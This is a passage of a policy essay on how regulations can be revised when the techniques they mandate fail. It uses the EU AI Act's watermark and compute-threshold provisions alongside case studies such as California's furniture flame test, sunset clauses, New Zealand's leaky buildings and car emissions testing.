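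The list does include the computing-power threshold, the 10²⁵ training operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* obliges the Commission to amend this figure "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, and gives two examples of developments that might require a change. Faster hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more ordinary models cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms produce the same abilities with less computing, which is a reason to lower it. If algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026, far below the threshold. The Commission can still classify such a model individually if it notices the model.

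In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Nicholas Caputo (2025) also pointed out that developers were starting to improve models by letting them reason for longer when answering, which a count of training operations largely misses. He expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because it is the only clear cut-off officials have. His broader premise, that gains from larger training runs were running out, was premature, but the objection to counting only training operations does not depend on it.

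The Commission has been under pressure to update the threshold. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on an update, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Yet in April 2026, with tens of models expected to cross the threshold within months, the Commission had still not committed itself, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The threshold was unchanged when the amended Act took effect in July. The procedure for changing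 it allows at most six months for objections, but the Commission had not used it in the previous year.

The rules that replace a failed code of practice could be harder to correct than the code itself. If the Commission no longer considered the marking Code adequate, Article 50(7) would let it set common rules for applying the law through an implementing act, which a committee of member states votes on first. Those rules could replace the watermark with something better, but could not abolish the duty to mark. They would also bind every provider, including those that never signed the Code. To change them, the Commission would have to take a new implementing act through the committee, whereas signatories to the voluntary Code can already switch to a technique that performs at least as well.

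Harmonised standards have their own correction procedure. Under the EU's 2012 regulation on standards, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it believes a standard does not meet the law's requirements. The Commission can then restrict the standard's legal effect or withdraw it. Firms that followed the standard would lose their presumption of conformity but would still have the underlying duty. There are almost no AI standards yet to which this power could apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, counts one published standard, on quality management, and says that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

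### Whether the AI Act can absorb change

The political scientists Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) think the Act's design is the problem. *A question of style?* compares the EU's attempt to anticipate risks in one comprehensive law with the American practice of legislating state by state, once a specific danger is clear. It finds that the American approach leaves more room to learn from experience, because one state can copy what worked in another. In the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, Trein says that adjusting the Act in response to evidence "has already proven harder than repealing parts of it", which the university calls a "rigidity trap".

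In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (July 2026), Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, defends the Act against critics who say ChatGPT made it obsolete. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and did not address general-purpose models, he writes, but member states and Parliament added rules for them during the negotiations. They left the details to a code of practice, which Uuk calls "a mechanism for updating expectations without reopening the law", and set up an AI Office that now has more than 125 staff.

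Uuk's history shows that lawmakers can adapt a draft, which is much easier than changing a law in force. He also has a stake, since he contributed to the provisions he defends. But his point about codes is good, and the study's conclusion is too pessimistic if it means that the EU can only retreat, since the 2026 amendments also added a ban on apps that undress people in images without their consent. The computing threshold is the study's best evidence, but it counts more against the Commission than against the text, which already provides a way to change the number.

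The American record is mixed as well. California has amended its AI Transparency Act twice in two years, which fits the study's account of states learning from experience. But a California furniture rule stayed in force for 38 years, long after researchers had shown it did not work.

### Written criteria for dropping a measure

An agency can decide in advance what would count as failure. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, pays hospitals less if they do not report a set of quality measures, and its regulations list eight factors for removing one. They include:

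- nearly all hospitals do so well that the measure no longer separates them;
- the measure no longer matches clinical guidelines;
- better scores do not lead to better results for patients;
- collecting or publishing the data has harmful side effects;
- the costs outweigh the benefits.

Medicare defines the first of these numerically. Hospitals at the 75th and 90th percentiles must have statistically indistinguishable scores, and the spread of scores, after trimming the extremes, must be no more than a tenth of the average. The other factors require judgment, and Medicare may keep a measure that meets one of them. It usually removes measures through its yearly rule-making, but if it believes a measure endangers patients, it can stop using the measure at once, tell hospitals why, and complete the formalities later.

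Hospitals used to report to Medicare whether they gave beta-blockers to heart attack patients on arrival. In 2005, a very large trial found that early treatment raised the risk of shock. Medicare dropped this beta-blocker measure because of safety concerns, starting with patients discharged in April 2009. An emergency power did not guarantee a fast response, because someone still had to decide that the new evidence was strong enough.

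The AI Act has no equivalent list. The Commission must monitor whether codes achieve their objectives, but no rule specifies which test result would make the marking Code inadequate. A simple written trigger could, for example, require the Commission to suspend its acceptance of any watermark that independent testers detect in fewer than 90% of images after ordinary editing, with false positives held at 1%. In Lee and Cho's tests, Tree-Ring would have fallen below that line with every editing tool, and the other seven designs would have passed. A fixed trigger can become outdated, and companies would tune their watermarks to the chosen edits, but it would still force the Commission to respond to a bad result or explain why it had not.

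### California's furniture test

In 1975 California adopted Technical Bulletin 117, which required the foam inside upholstered furniture to resist a small open flame for 12 seconds. The bulletin did not name a chemical, but manufacturers met it by adding flame retardants to the foam, often at several per cent of the foam's weight. Many sold the same furniture throughout the United States.

The test exposed bare foam to the flame, but real sofas have covers. A burning cover produces a much larger fire than the test flame and ignites the treated foam anyway. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission burned full-size chairs with treated and untreated foam and reported in 2012 that the treated ones were not meaningfully safer. The test also left out smouldering cigarettes, which cause many of the deadliest furniture fires.

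Meanwhile the chemicals spread into homes. In a study published in 2012, Heather Stapleton of Duke University and colleagues analysed foam from 102 American couches and found flame retardants in 85% of them. The most common in older couches was pentaBDE, a mixture that manufacturers phased out around 2005 because it persists in the environment and builds up in people's bodies. In newer couches it was chlorinated tris, which clothing makers had stopped using in children's pyjamas in the 1970s over fears of cancer. Manufacturers replaced one suspect chemical with another because the flame test had not changed.

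State Senator Mark Leno repeatedly proposed bills to change the test, but they failed amid heavy lobbying by flame retardant makers. In 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* revealed that a group campaigning for the chemicals in the name of fire safety was a front for those companies. Governor Jerry Brown then told the state's furniture bureau to rewrite the standard. The new version, TB 117-2013, dropped the open-flame test and instead tests whether cover fabrics and other materials resist smouldering. It does not ban flame retardants, but manufacturers no longer need them to pass.

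The old test had been in place for 37 years when Brown ordered the revision, which took about a year and a half. The bureau could have rewritten the test much earlier without a new law, but nobody with the power to start a revision had a strong enough reason to do so, and the companies that sold the chemicals had a very strong reason to prevent one. AI mandates may create similar defenders, such as firms that sell detection tools or audits that the law requires others to buy.

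### Polygraph screening at the Department of Energy

Sometimes an agency accepts that a technique is inaccurate but keeps it for another reason. In 1999, after a spying scare at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress ordered the US Department of Energy to screen staff in sensitive jobs with polygraphs, which record signs of stress such as sweating and changes in breathing during questioning. Congress later asked for a scientific review and told the department to take the results into account in a new rule.

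*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the resulting report by a committee of the National Research Council, concluded that the test was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and made a fairly generous assumption about the test's accuracy. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag 1,598 innocent people, so only about one flagged employee in 200 would be a spy. If they set it to flag just 39 innocent people, eight of the ten spies would pass. No setting solves the problem, because spies are so rare that even a small error rate flags far more loyal employees than spies.

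Supporters of screening replied that it works as a deterrent. A would-be spy may not apply for a job that involves a polygraph, and an employee who expects one may confess to something or behave better. The committee agreed that this could happen, but noted that the effect depends on people's belief in the test rather than its accuracy. It also warned that officials who trust the polygraph too much may relax other precautions.

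Deterrence is a legitimate reason to keep an inaccurate technique, but it is easy to claim and hard to check. An agency that relies on it has a motive not to publish error rates, since publishing them would weaken the effect. A weak watermark could be defended on the same grounds, because it may discourage casual fakers who do not know how easily it can be removed. This defence would be much less convincing once removal tools were public, as they already are for Claude's text.

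In April 2003 the department proposed to keep its polygraph programme unchanged. By September, under pressure from senators, it had proposed cutting the number of people liable to screening from more than 20,000 to about 4,500. Its final rule, in 2006, ended blanket screening and limited the test mainly to cases with specific grounds, such as unresolved concerns about an employee's foreign contacts.

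## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

For 37 years, nothing obliged California to re-examine its furniture test. Legislators can create that obligation when they pass a rule. A sunset clause makes the rule expire on a set date unless someone renews it, while a review clause keeps it in force but requires someone to re-examine it by a set date. A sunset clause is stronger, but it can also end a useful safeguard if the legislature runs out of time to renew it.

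### How an expiry date reverses the default

Suppose a statute requires AI companies to watermark images and the watermark stops working. To end the requirement, its opponents have to get a repeal bill through the committees and both chambers and past a possible veto. A company that sells watermark detectors only has to stop the bill at one of those stages. If the statute has a sunset clause, the requirement expires unless legislators renew it, so the seller has to get a renewal bill through every stage and opponents only have to stop it at one.

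Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent statutes differ formally only in whether they lapse or continue when the legislature does nothing. The difference matters because passing a bill is much harder than blocking one. The US Constitution requires this kind of expiry for army funding, which Congress can approve for no more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force legislators to reconsider the need for an army and vote on it in front of their constituents.

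Lawmakers can attach a date to a watermarking rule in several ways:

| Clause | Example | If nobody acts by the date |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The marking duty expires on 1 January 2030 unless the legislature renews it. | The whole duty ends. |
| Review clause | The regulator must report on the watermark by 1 January 2030. | Everything stays in force. |
| Conditional sunset | The duty expires on 1 January 2030 unless testers can detect the mark in 90% of edited images. | The duty ends, even if the mark would have passed. |
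| Expiry of the technique only | Watermarks stop counting as compliance on 1 January 2030 unless the regulator approves them again. | Companies must still mark their images, by another method. |

The labels vary in practice. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) describe some sunset clauses that make a law expire automatically and others that make expiry depend on a vote of the legislature. US energy agencies use "conditional sunset" for a rule that expires unless the agency decides to extend it. That decision need not involve any test of whether the rule works.

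If expiry depends on a test, someone has to declare the result. Gangur's *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* sorts these clauses by how certain the public can be about whether they have been triggered. At one end, a public authority announces in an official register that the condition has been met. At the other, the condition depends on a private body and may never become public, and Gangur questions whether such a clause is legal at all. A watermarking duty that lapsed as soon as any laboratory published a bad result would be close to that end, because companies would have to guess which results counted. A regulator could avoid this by naming the test in advance and announcing the result itself.

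When a mandated safeguard fails, the best sunset clause ends only the requirement to use that technique and keeps the underlying duty. This has the same effect as the narrow amendment that the Supreme Court described in *State Farm*. But it needs a working alternative, because if signed metadata also failed, no company could meet the duty.

### When a rule should expire by default

Gersen thinks permanent statutes are better than temporary ones unless lawmakers' first judgment is likely to be wrong. A fixed term gives legislators a later chance to use what they have learned, so Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks.

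In the invented example used earlier, a doubtful rule was worth keeping if its technique had more than a 38% chance of working. The default matters only if nobody acts when the date arrives, so lawmakers should ask how likely the technique is to be working by then.

If a technique fails at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that it still works after *T* years is e^(−rT). With r = 0.5 (a 39% chance of failing in any one year), the chance is 37% after two years and 8% after five. A rule mandating such a technique should expire by default, although at two years expiring and staying in force are almost equally good defaults. With r = 0.1, the chance is still 61% after five years, so the rule should stay in force by default, with a review clause to catch failures.

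Kysar (2011) disputes the benefit that Gersen expects, arguing that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. This is a serious objection, because setting an expiry date does not produce evidence. If nobody has tested the watermark by 2030, legislators will know as little about whether it works as they did when they passed the law.

Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds a similar weakness in experimental regulations, which are temporary rules that officials adopt partly to learn from the results. She argues that officials often design them so poorly that the results have little internal validity, meaning it is hard to tell whether the rule caused the outcomes. The staggered start dates and exempt groups described earlier would help, but officials have to arrange them before the rule begins.

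In an article that discusses platforms such as Uber and Airbnb, Ranchordás advises regulators to delay some rules until they know more about a product or people use it widely. For technologies that might be dangerous, Ranchordás proposes "sunrise clauses", which set out in advance the safety measures that developers must consider. A sunrise clause for text watermarks could have listed the edits a mark would eventually have to survive, years before developers had any duty to use one.

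### Planned adaptation

Some regulators schedule the research as well as the decision. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) uses the term "planned adaptation" for programmes in which the regulator has committed in advance to re-evaluating a policy from scratch, and someone systematically tries to produce new evidence for that re-evaluation.

Such programmes are rare. McCray and colleagues collected 32 US federal initiatives for revising rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found that only five were programmes of this kind. They excluded more than half of the 32 because they could not confirm that the initiatives had happened or because the initiatives had not changed anything substantial. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept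 such a promise.

Other initiatives met only one of the two conditions. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects. NHTSA published a series of evaluations of its past safety rules, but the staff whom the researchers interviewed knew of no case in which the agency had used one to adjust a rule.

Air quality is the fullest of the five examples. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. EPA's research staff summarise the science, outside specialists check the summary, and officials decide whether to change the limit. For particulate matter (soot and dust in the air), Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to feed into the reviews. The particulate limit first covered all suspended particles. As studies showed that smaller particles did more damage, EPA narrowed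 it to particles under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5.

EPA ended up regulating a different thing from the one it had started with, which is a much bigger change than correcting a number. But it also missed the five-year deadlines, and it began several of the reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. Outsiders could enforce the deadline, whereas they can't enforce a promise that an agency makes to itself.

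All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, has no part in deciding the probable cause. Congress separated the two in 1975, after cargo doors on DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics accused the FAA of resisting the Board's recommendations. An AI regulator that had chosen a watermarking technique would likewise be a poor judge of whether it worked.

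McCray and colleagues suggest that agencies resist reopening their rules because officials worry that they cannot fairly enforce a rule they may soon soften, that changing course will look weak, and that revisiting old rules will use up some of a small budget for writing new ones. Where planned adaptation exists, Congress or someone else outside the agency usually imposed it.

### What governments did with expiry dates

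Many US states passed general sunset laws in the late 1970s, under which agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. Reviews typically take place every four to twelve years, according to the Mercatus Center (2015), a research centre at George Mason University. Legislative staff or state auditors carry out each review and recommend ending the agency or law, changing it or leaving it alone.

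Gersen reports that these laws soon fell out of favour because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, wrote in 1982 that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which he guessed they would have repealed anyway. A more positive study of Tennessee argued that sunset laws had led legislators to review agencies more. The Mercatus Center concluded that the reviews are best understood as a bargaining tool that gives part-time legislatures more influence over what agencies do. A legislature can gain that influence without learning whether any particular safeguard works.

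On 19 January 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a far broader rule, under which almost all of its regulations would expire unless it assessed them in time. The department would have had to assess most existing regulations within about five years, and every ten years after that. Santa Clara County in California and other plaintiffs sued in March 2021. The department postponed the rule and then withdrew it in May 2022, before it had taken effect.

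The Department of Health and Human Services' *Withdrawing Rule on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2022) explains why the department dropped its plan to let regulations expire unless they were reviewed. The department had originally estimated that assessing one regulation would take 3 to 10 hours, but raised this to 40 to 100. It expected to save about $70 million a year by dropping the plan. In 2021 it had dismissed worries about lost protections by assuming that no regulation would actually expire. It no longer believed this in 2022, because its staff could not do all the reviews without neglecting other work.

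The department also concluded that the plan was illegal. Thousands of regulations could have expired because officials had not finished analyzing their effects on small businesses, regardless of the regulations' benefits to patients. *State Farm* requires an agency to give reasons for rescinding a rule, and a rule that expired automatically over missing paperwork would end without any. The department accepted that it could lawfully add a sunset clause to a single rule after public comment on that rule's expiry.

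A new administration with different policies wrote this account, so it had a motive to stress the costs. But before the change of government, almost all of the more than 500 public comments on the original proposal had opposed it, and two of the few in favour came from the person who had drafted its cost estimates.

President Trump revived the idea for energy in April 2025 with Executive Order 14270, which told several agencies to set their energy regulations to expire in one year and to let the public comment on each regulation's costs and benefits before then. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity and gas markets, read the order narrowly and left out rules it considered necessary to its legal duties. Its *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled “Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy”* (2025) gave expiry dates to 53 regulations that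 were outdated, duplicative or hardly used. One had mattered only between 2003 and July 2005, and another 17 concerned parts of a gas law that Congress had already repealed.

Morgan Lewis' *FERC Final Rules to Sunset Certain Energy Regulations* (2025) noted that none of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's more significant regulations was on the list of those set to expire. Even so, the Commission removed the expiry date for non-binding guidance on smart electricity grids after someone objected. The other 52 regulations were due to expire on 5 December 2026 unless the Commission extended them.

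The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) added expiry dates to some of its regulations, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* gives the date as 8 January 2027. Objections delayed the expiry date of one regulation, which requires designers of new nuclear plants to assess what would happen if a large aircraft hit the plant. In April 2026 the regulator set that date at 8 April 2027, with the option of extending it by up to five years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026).

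The Department of Energy followed in May 2026, when its *Zero-Based Regulating* added expiry dates to more than 20 rules, on subjects from nuclear power to greenhouse gas reporting, as E&E News' *DOE moves to sunset ‘outdated’ regulations* reported. The department issued the dates as a "direct final rule", a fast procedure for uncontroversial changes, and critics complained that this bypassed public comment. It promised to switch to the ordinary procedure if it received significant objections by 29 June.

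The energy order repeated the pattern that Calabresi had seen in the states. Expiry dates were easy to put on regulations that nobody used, but caused disputes when put on safeguards still in use. The order set a deadline for those safeguards without providing evidence about whether they worked.

### The temporary airbag test

In the 1990s airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed some children and small adults. The U.S. Code required airbags in 95% of each manufacturer's cars from September 1996, so NHTSA could not drop the requirement, but it could change the test that airbags had to pass. Standard 208 required a full-scale crash into a barrier with unbelted dummies, and manufacturers used powerful airbags to pass. In March 1997 NHTSA let them use a gentler sled test instead, in which a moving sled imitates the jolt of a crash, so that they could quickly reduce the force.

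The expiry date applied to one way of complying with the airbag requirement, and the requirement itself remained. When NHTSA proposed the change, it expected it to last until manufacturers had phased in "smart" airbags, which adjust to the occupant. The final rule instead set an expiry date of September 2001, although nobody knew whether the better airbags or the rules for them would be ready by then.

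If the sled test had expired before a new rule was ready, manufacturers would have had only the old crash test, and some might have gone back to the powerful airbags. Congress prevented this in the Transportation Equity Act of 1998, which directed NHTSA to write a rule requiring advanced airbags and kept the sled test available until that rule replaced it.

NHTSA also received petitions to make the sled test permanent, which it lists in its proposal for advanced airbags, *Motor vehicle safety standards*. Instead, its 2000 rule replaced the sled test with a barrier crash test for unbelted occupants and added new tests using dummies of different sizes.

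Congress's intervention is better seen as a correction than as a failure of the sunset clause, even though the expiry date never took effect. The sled test was always meant to be a stopgap, and it ended when a better rule was ready. Expiry on a fixed date is dangerous if the law then reverts to something worse, and regulators already knew that the old test encouraged dangerous airbags. An AI law that lets an old watermarking requirement expire should specify what companies must do from the next day.

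### Review dates in AI law

The EU's AI rules rely on review clauses. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review the marking Code at least every two years and may update it sooner in response to new technology or experience with the rules. Counting from the Code's publication, the first review should come by June 2028.

Under Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission must report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether to change the list of systems that have transparency duties. It must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission must propose amendments if necessary, but no part of the Act expires if the Commission is late.

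California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". Utah is one of the few states to have used a sunset clause for AI. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which requires some businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI, took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. In 2025 legislators extended it to July 2027. A year was probably too short to learn much about the law, and the extension gave legislators more time without making the law permanent.

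*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compared how prominent AI frameworks, including the AI Act and NIST's voluntary risk framework, can be changed. All of them had some mechanism for change, but none specified what information should lead to one. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect, since rules that try to anticipate everything are bound to miss something. Their argument holds for the content of a new rule, which is hard to write in advance, but a regulator can still specify what evidence starts a review and leave the outcome open.

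### How long a failed technique stays required

How often should reviews happen? Suppose again that a technique fails at a constant rate *r* per year and that the regulator reviews it after *T* years. On average the technique works for (1 − e^(−rT))/r of those years. It is useless for the rest of the time, but the law still requires it:

expected time required after failing = T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

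At a failure rate of r = 0.5 per year, a review every two years leaves a failed technique in force for 0.74 years on average, or 37% of the period. A review every five years leaves it in force for 3.2 years, or 63%. At a fifth of that failure rate, the figures fall to 0.19 and 1.1 years. A two-year cycle therefore makes sense for AI watermarks if they fail quickly, while a five-year cycle may be enough for brakes. The formula underestimates this time for techniques that never worked, such as a text watermark on computer code, because they stay in force for the whole period.

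Those averages include techniques that do not fail before the review. For those that do, the average wait for the review is 1.2 years on a two-year cycle and 3.4 years on a five-year cycle. The regulator then has to change the rule. If that takes a year, the total waits are 2.2 and 4.4 years.

A regulator that already reviews every two years could switch to yearly reviews, which would cut the average wait by about 0.6 years. It could instead keep the two-year schedule and shorten the procedure for changing the rule from a year to three months, which would save 0.75 years with half as many reviews. The marking Code has an advantage because signatories can replace a failed watermark without waiting for the Commission to amend anything.

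Reviews that start when evidence arrives make a much larger difference. Suppose independent testers notice a failure six months after it happens, on average, and their finding starts a review at once. With r = 0.5, the time a technique is expected to stay in force after failing drops from 0.74 to 0.26 years on a two-year cycle, and from 3.2 to 0.45 years on a five-year cycle. The length of the cycle then matters much less. Scheduled reviews are still useful for techniques that nobody outside the company can test, such as a text watermark whose detector is open only to approved groups.

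Real techniques do not fail at a constant rate. Several watermarks may fail in the same week if someone publishes a good removal tool, which is another reason not to rely only on fixed dates.

### Objections to expiry dates

The most obvious risk is that a law people still need will lapse. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Some members proposed extending the ban or making it permanent, but it expired in 2004 without its opponents needing a majority to repeal it. A regulator can reduce this risk by letting only the requirement to use the technique expire, or by tying the expiry to a replacement, as Congress did with the sled test. Allowing a short extension also helps. The abandoned health department rule would have allowed one of up to a year for each regulation, and in late 2005 Congress gave itself three extra months to finish debating the Patriot Act, its main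 counter-terrorism law after the September 2001 attacks.

Renewal can also become automatic, which defeats the purpose of a sunset date. Congress renewed most of the Patriot Act's temporary provisions in March 2006, although Gersen describes the debate as particularly intense. Legislators who must vote every few years on something they do not understand will tend to repeat their last vote. They would have more evidence if the law required an independent test report before any renewal and provided enough time and money for the tests.

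Each expiry also gives the companies that profit from a rule, and those that pay for it, another occasion to lobby, and some legislators may welcome this because both sides will seek their support. But less money is at stake each time. Gersen's discounting formula values a permanent benefit of *v* a year at v/(1 − δ), where δ is the value today of one unit received next year, and a benefit that lasts *n* years at a fraction 1 − δⁿ of that. With δ = 0.9, a five-year rule is worth 41% as much to a seller of watermark detectors as a permanent one, so the seller should spend less to get it, and then spend again to renew it. It is harder for the seller to win renewal by lobbying alone if an agency makes the decision and has to give reasons that a court can examine.

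Finally, companies may invest less in complying with a rule that could soon disappear. Suppose a better watermarking system costs 100 and would save a company 30 a year while the rule is in force. If the rule lasts five years, the system saves 150 and is worth buying. If the rule expires after two years and the company thinks there is a 50% chance of renewal for two more, it expects to save only 60 + 30 = 90, so it will keep its cheaper system. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies may even prefer a poor rule that stays the same to one that keeps changing.

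In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, Ranchordás (2015) answers the general worry about legal certainty by arguing that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society and so provide certainty in the long run. This will not persuade a company that has to decide this year whether to buy the system. The company would have a better reason to invest if the technique could expire but the duty to mark images could not, because its staff, testing equipment and records of past output would still be useful for whatever mark came next.

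## Outcome-based standards

An outcome-based standard can outlast any one technique and needs no expiry date. If a provider's watermark stops achieving the required result, the provider can switch to a better one without waiting for a legislature, an agency or a review.

Outcome-based standards work only if lawmakers define a measurable outcome, the test predicts what happens outside the laboratory, and the regulator can check compliance. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warned that such standards work poorly when regulators cannot define, measure or monitor performance well enough. He also found that the case for them was still mostly theoretical, although American presidents of both parties had told agencies to prefer them.

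### How performance standards go wrong

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes four weaknesses of performance standards in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). One is that they can still lead to conflict. Businesses and environmental groups have often sued the EPA over its emission limits, although supporters expect flexible rules to cause fewer disputes. Another is that a firm free to choose its method can choose one that deceives the regulator.

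A firm can also obey the law and still defeat its purpose by doing whatever passes the test most cheaply, which Coglianese compares to "teaching to the test". The last weakness is tunnel vision. US regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open, and manufacturers complied by making containers that many adults could not open either. Some adults then left their aspirin bottles open, which made poisoning more likely. Regulators took years to add a test for adults. A rule that scored AI safety filters only on the attacks they block would have the same flaw, since a filter could score perfectly by blocking every request.

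Coglianese accepts that any kind of rule can have these problems, but he thinks performance standards are more exposed to some of them because they focus attention on a few specified goals.

### New Zealand's leaking buildings

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code that came into force on 1 January 1993. Builders could still follow an officially approved method, or propose an "alternative solution" and show through tests, comparisons or expert advice that it met the code. The government hoped this would make building cheaper and more innovative.

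Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes how the new houses failed. From the mid-1990s buyers wanted a Mediterranean style without eaves, in which builders fixed a continuous outer skin of fibre cement or plastered polystyrene over a timber frame. Builders often left no gap behind the skin for water to drain, and from 1995 they often used untreated timber. New Zealand's heavy rain tends to come with strong wind, which drove water into the joints, where it was trapped and rotted the frames. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had the problem, and that dealing with its central figure of 42,000 homes would cost NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 each.

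*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) cites an official inquiry that found the building code had no performance objective for providing shelter and too little detail on keeping out moisture. The approved methods covered only generic materials such as weatherboards and brick veneer, according to *A Verification Method for Prevention of Penetration of Moisture* (2003). Councils and private certifiers therefore had to judge the newer claddings themselves, and they did not know how. Developers could also choose between a council and a private certifier, which May thinks lowered approval standards.

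Similar claddings leaked in Vancouver and in parts of the United States, where the codes were more prescriptive. May concludes that New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old rules too, but would have caught them before they became a crisis. Vancouver stopped builders from using the cladding until Canada updated its code. In New Zealand, the symptoms appeared in the mid-1990s, and the scandal broke in 2002. Zuccollo (2012) adds that the industry had forgotten earlier cladding failures and knew little about experience abroad. *Weathertight Buildings and Performance Based Regulation* points to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code, and to confusion about who should analyse failures. An outcome-based rule lets firms change their methods quickly, but the regulator still needs to learn quickly which new methods fail.

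The repair bill overstates the cost of the change in the rules. Layton notes that NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices is about NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices, before any discounting for the years that passed until the repairs. A fair comparison would also subtract the cost of leaks that would have happened anyway and count the savings from cheaper building methods. Layton does not rule out that the change was worth making. In 2004 the government replaced the regime with one that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as "still performance-based but more conservative".

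### Cars that passed the test

In 2009 the EU set binding limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars, with the kind of precise number that New Zealand's building code lacked. Manufacturers met the 2015 target of 130 grams per kilometre two years early. Laboratories measured emissions by running cars on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s.

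Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) compared the official figures with the fuel that about 1.3 million cars in eight countries actually used. They wrote their report, *From Laboratory to Road*, for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Across 15 data sources, the gap between road and official emissions grew from about 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017. The table shows their estimates for the average new car, based on fuel use that German drivers recorded on a website.

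| Year | Official CO₂ (g/km) | Estimated CO₂ on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 51 grams, but emissions on the road fell by only 19. Drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical, but the gap between official and road emissions widened in all 15 sources, including company fleets and magazine tests.

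Much of the gap arose without fraud. One study that Tietge and colleagues cite attributed more than half of it to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory procedure. Another attributed more than a third to manufacturers' own measurements of driving resistance, which were lower than those of independent organisations. Laboratories also ran the test with the air conditioning off. A manufacturer that reported realistic values had to spend more to reach the same target.

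Volkswagen went further and broke the law, this time on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Its software apparently detected when a car was connected to laboratory equipment, and on the road its diesel cars seem to have emitted up to 40 times as much as the legal limits implied. Volkswagen evaded the US standard for seven years. As Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, regulators learned of it only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

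The EPA had seen something similar in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines passed a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. On the road, the engines' computers allegedly changed the fuel mix after a period of driving. The makers denied installing illegal devices and settled. The trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The EPA kept relying on a fixed laboratory test even though it knew engine makers could defeat one.

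After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU added a test on real roads with portable equipment. The Commission multiplied the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, 80 milligrams per kilometre, by a "conformity factor" of 2.1, which allowed cars to emit 168 milligrams per kilometre in the road test (DieselNet, *EU court rejects “excessively high” RDE NOx limits*, 2018). Some allowance was reasonable because portable equipment is less exact than a laboratory, but an allowance of more than 100% raised the limit.

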